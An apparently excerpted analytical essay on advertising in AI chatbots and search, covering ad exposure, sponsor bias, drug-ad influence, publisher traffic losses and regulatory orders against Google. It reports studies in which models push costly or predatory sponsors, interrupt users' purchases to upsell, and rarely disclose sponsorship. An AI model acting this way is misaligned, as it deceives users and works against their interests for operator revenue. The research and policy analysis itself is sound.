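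*ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the marketing firm SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads in ChatGPT on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. At the end of August, OpenAI put its ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, although many of them see no ads. The average gain from keeping someone for one more message must therefore be tiny at present.

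It may not stay tiny. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the return they get from Google. One known account paid $1.72. We can't infer the typical price from a single account, but if others pay as much, OpenAI will have to lower its prices or make the ads work better, which could mean putting them closer to the answer.

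Google's AI Overviews don't seem to earn it more ad clicks immediately. In Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment, hiding the overviews did not measurably change clicks on ads. Google could still benefit if the overviews keep people from moving to ChatGPT, but an experiment that short would not detect this.

### Who sees the ads

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, examines who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost versions. Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and Ro Encarnación had created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. They ran more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That is about three ads per 100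 conversations, far fewer than SE Ranking found, probably because SE Ranking's figure covers only commercial queries.

The ads were clearly separate from the text of the response, as OpenAI had promised. Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods got more ads. The odds of getting an ad were 2% lower for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so they would be about a third lower in a neighbourhood where the median was $20,000 higher. The researchers can't explain the pattern and don't claim that OpenAI targets poorer people.

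This is good evidence about where the ads appear, but it doesn't show whether advertising affects the choice of response. ChatGPT could keep every ad in its own box and still answer when a link would have been better, because the box appears under the answer. If advertising does bias that choice, poorer users may be the most affected, since they see the most ads.

### How readily models favour a sponsor

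*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the choice of response. The study tested 23 models, mostly as flight-booking assistants. Their instructions, which a company would normally write, suggested giving priority to certain sponsoring airlines but did not require it. The sponsored flights cost much more than the others.

In one test, the user asked to buy a ticket from a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, so the right response was to complete the purchase. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in about 90% of trials, and Grok 4.1 did so in all of them. In another test, the model could completely solve the user's problem itself, but Gemini 3 Pro still recommended a sponsor's service for the same task 31% of the time.

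The interrupted purchase and the unnecessary service are both errors in the response policy. In the first, the assistant delayed a hand-off to sell something else, and in the second it handed the user on when they needed only an answer. The rule predicts such errors when the operator earns sales fees.

The models also changed the content of their answers. When they had to recommend one of two flights, 18 of the 23 models chose the sponsored one more than half the time, even though it was nearly twice the price. Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. The models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%), the reverse of the pattern in ChatGPT's ads. GPT-5.1 also recommended a sponsor likely to harm the user, such as a predatory lender, in 71% of trials.

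The results show that a company could bias its assistant with a gentle suggestion, without retraining the model or giving an order that would look bad in court. They don't show that ChatGPT or Gemini contains sponsorship instructions, because Wu and colleagues wrote the ones they tested. The models, which are about a year old, varied a good deal in how well they resisted, so training can probably make them more resistant.

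An ad can influence a model's recommendations even when no one instructs the model to favour the product. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a study in which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians. They presented each case alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug ad. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% of the time with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

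Many of these shifts were between appropriate treatments, and the ads didn't clearly increase recommendations of poor drugs or unsupported supplements. A check for medical errors could therefore miss the influence. Readers would also have trouble noticing it, because the models mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of the written responses that the researchers checked for such mentions.

In the drug test, the models chose among treatments, and the researchers didn't measure whether an ad made them more likely to answer when they should have referred the patient to a doctor. The set-up also differs from ChatGPT's, where the ad goes below a finished response. If OpenAI keeps ads out of the text that the model reads, the ads can't sway the model in this way. But an assistant that searches the web reads web pages, and many pages about medicines contain promotional text that could influence its answers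 even if it shows no ads.

An AI assistant may also favour its own company. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models to rank AI products and compared the rankings with benchmark results. Models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions too high on average, and the bias was strongest in OpenAI's models. The bias is small and may come from the training data rather than a commercial decision. It still matters for hand-offs, because an assistant that picks a tool for the user may pick one made by its own company. Google's AI Overviews also cite Google's own sites more often than ordinary search results do.

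### When answers take visits from their sources

Answers can also affect the supply of sources. AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared, a loss of 25 clicks per 100 searches. Radsch reports that links in the overviews accounted for only about 7% of the remaining website clicks, or fewer than three per 100 searches. The losses fell mainly on the top three ordinary results, which are often the pages that answer the question best.

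Suppose a site that tests vacuum cleaners earns $10,000 a month from people who arrive through search and spends $8,000 on testing. If it loses 40% of those visits, its income falls to $6,000, and it has to test fewer machines or close. An assistant can keep summarising the old tests for a while, but it will have no reliable source for next year's models. Its answers will then be less likely to be right, and showing sources will be less useful.

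The operator has little reason to prevent this. If each answer reduced the value of sources to later users by a total of 0.05, a careful operator would raise its threshold by 0.05/(b + c), or 0.025 for the museum question. But if it were the only one to do so, its rivals would keep summarising the same pages, and the site would still lose most of the visits.

News organisations, product testers and specialist reference sites are more at risk than parliaments or museums because they depend much more on website visits. A parliament publishes its statutes whether or not anyone visits its website, and a museum cares more about visitors to its building. Machine-written pages cost almost nothing to produce, so they may replace some of what the publishers at risk stop writing. Assistants already cite many machine-written pages.

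The experiment shows the loss of clicks convincingly, but it lasted two weeks and didn't measure whether any site published less. Publishers can also charge readers or sell licences to AI companies. For now, the claim that AI answers will deprive their sources of the income they need to keep publishing is a reasonable forecast based on the lost visits. To test it, researchers would have to follow what sites publish over several years.

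Even if total clicks have held steady, as Google claims, a site that relies on short factual questions could lose most of its readers while other sites gain.

### The orders on Google

In September 2025, US judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to make the company let publishers opt out of its AI products. He wrote that the court had not heard testimony from a single publisher. Regulators elsewhere have since gone further.

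The UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google in June 2026 to let publishers withdraw their content from AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). Before that, publishers had to risk their search traffic to leave the summaries. Google said it would extend the control to other countries and did so on 31 August.

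Publishers have been slow to use Google's AI opt-out. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and other features together, so a publisher must leave all of them or none. Google had told publishers how often their pages appeared in these features but not how many clicks they got there. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the site Trusted Reviews: "Everyone is holding off." The order gave Google until 3 December 2026 to supply click data to UK publishers. Google hasn't said whether publishers elsewhere will get it.

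Even with good data, a publisher may not benefit from withdrawing alone from Google's overviews. Google can write the overview from other pages. The overview still takes clicks from the results below it, and the publisher loses its link in the overview. If every good source withdrew, Google would have little to summarise, and clicks might return to the 62 per 100 searches seen without overviews. Each publisher therefore does best if the others leave and it stays. This supports Radsch's view that letting publishers opt out one at a time will do little to reverse the damage.

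Opt-outs could also make answers worse. If the site with the best vacuum cleaner tests withdraws, the overview may rely on a weaker site, and the user won't know what is missing. Users gain only if the system detects that its evidence has become too weak and shows links instead. Google's published rules call for something like this, but the UK opt-out doesn't depend on it.

Google must offer controls for individual pages by 3 March 2027. These could produce better evidence than the present all-or-nothing switch, because a publisher could withdraw a random half of its pages and compare visits to the two halves without risking its whole site.

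Turkey's Competition Board adopted interim measures against Google on 8 October 2026 and announced them on 2 November, along with a full investigation. Google must not discriminate among news publishers, must reflect the economic value of their content, and must let them decide on its use in AI features without that choice affecting their visibility elsewhere on Google. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the announcement gives no deadline or technical method. The preliminary inquiry also examined whether Google's AI features shut out rival AI chatbots.

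The requirement about economic value could matter most, depending on how Google has to pay. A flat annual fee would support publishers but not change the choice of response to each request. A payment for every answer that uses a publisher's page would make answering more expensive and so raise the threshold for answering, just as revenue lowers it. If this payment were too high, Google might use free sources instead of the best ones, which would be bad for users.

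The European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content since December 2025. The case could lead to binding changes or fines of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue. On 29 October 2026, five French publishing organisations announced a complaint meant to add evidence from France, where AI Overviews launched in July. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the organisations' public statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong that evidence is.

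These cases are mainly about protecting publishers and competition. They may help keep good sources available, but none of them requires Google to show a link whenever one would serve the user better.

### Separating, labelling and controlling ads

OpenAI's separation of ads from answers addresses the serious risk that an advertiser could buy a recommendation. But OpenAI still has an incentive to keep people in the chat, whichever advertisers' ads they see. Users also can't check the separation themselves. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how people could trust a model's accuracy if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue. It also questions whether ChatGPT can reliably recognise the sensitive topics that OpenAI has promised to keep ads away from.

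People are likely to miss ads hidden in a chatbot's answers, and labels help them recognise the ads. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that slipped in hidden ads or one that labelled its ads. When someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, the chatbot with hidden ads would recommend a particular calorie-tracking app as if the advice were unbiased.

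Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclosing that a product was advertised reduced trust in the AI, even though users had asked for that kind of product. Lost trust may hurt operators, so they have a reason to make their ad labels faint, and regulators have a reason to set a standard for them. The models in Wu and colleagues' tests rarely disclosed sponsorship (GPT-5.1 failed to in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%), so the software around the model should add the label.

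However, labels can't reveal a biased choice of response. A sponsored flight can be labeled "sponsored", but if an assistant writes a paragraph when it should have linked a tenant to the relevant statute, there is no ad to label. The user sees an ordinary answer and doesn't know a better response was available.

Users can resist some steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that asking for a table, which took about thirty tokens, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table with prices makes it harder to hide that a sponsored flight costs twice as much as another. Users who want a source instead of an answer can similarly ask for the official page without a summary, or use Google's Web filter. These methods take little effort, but they work only for people who already suspect a problem.

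OpenAI also let free users turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. Researchers could use this option to test the effect of ads by creating matching accounts, turning ads off in a random half and sending the same requests to all of them. If OpenAI runs the same model for both groups, any consistent difference in how often ChatGPT answers, links or hands the user on would be evidence that advertising affects the choice. The test would miss a bias that OpenAI had built into the model for everyone.

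Detecting this bias requires access to the company's own decisions. The Mount Sinai researchers recommend testing models with and without promotional content, and an operator could do the same for its whole response policy. The operator would sample real requests, have independent reviewers choose the best response to each without knowing what any response earns, and compare their choices with the system's. If the system's choice earns more in most of the cases where they disagree, r is affecting the policy, whether or not anyone intended it. A regulator could require the company to publish the results separately for each class of request. Otherwise, a fair record on medical questions could hide a strong bias in shopping, where errors seem minor and advertisers are most interested.
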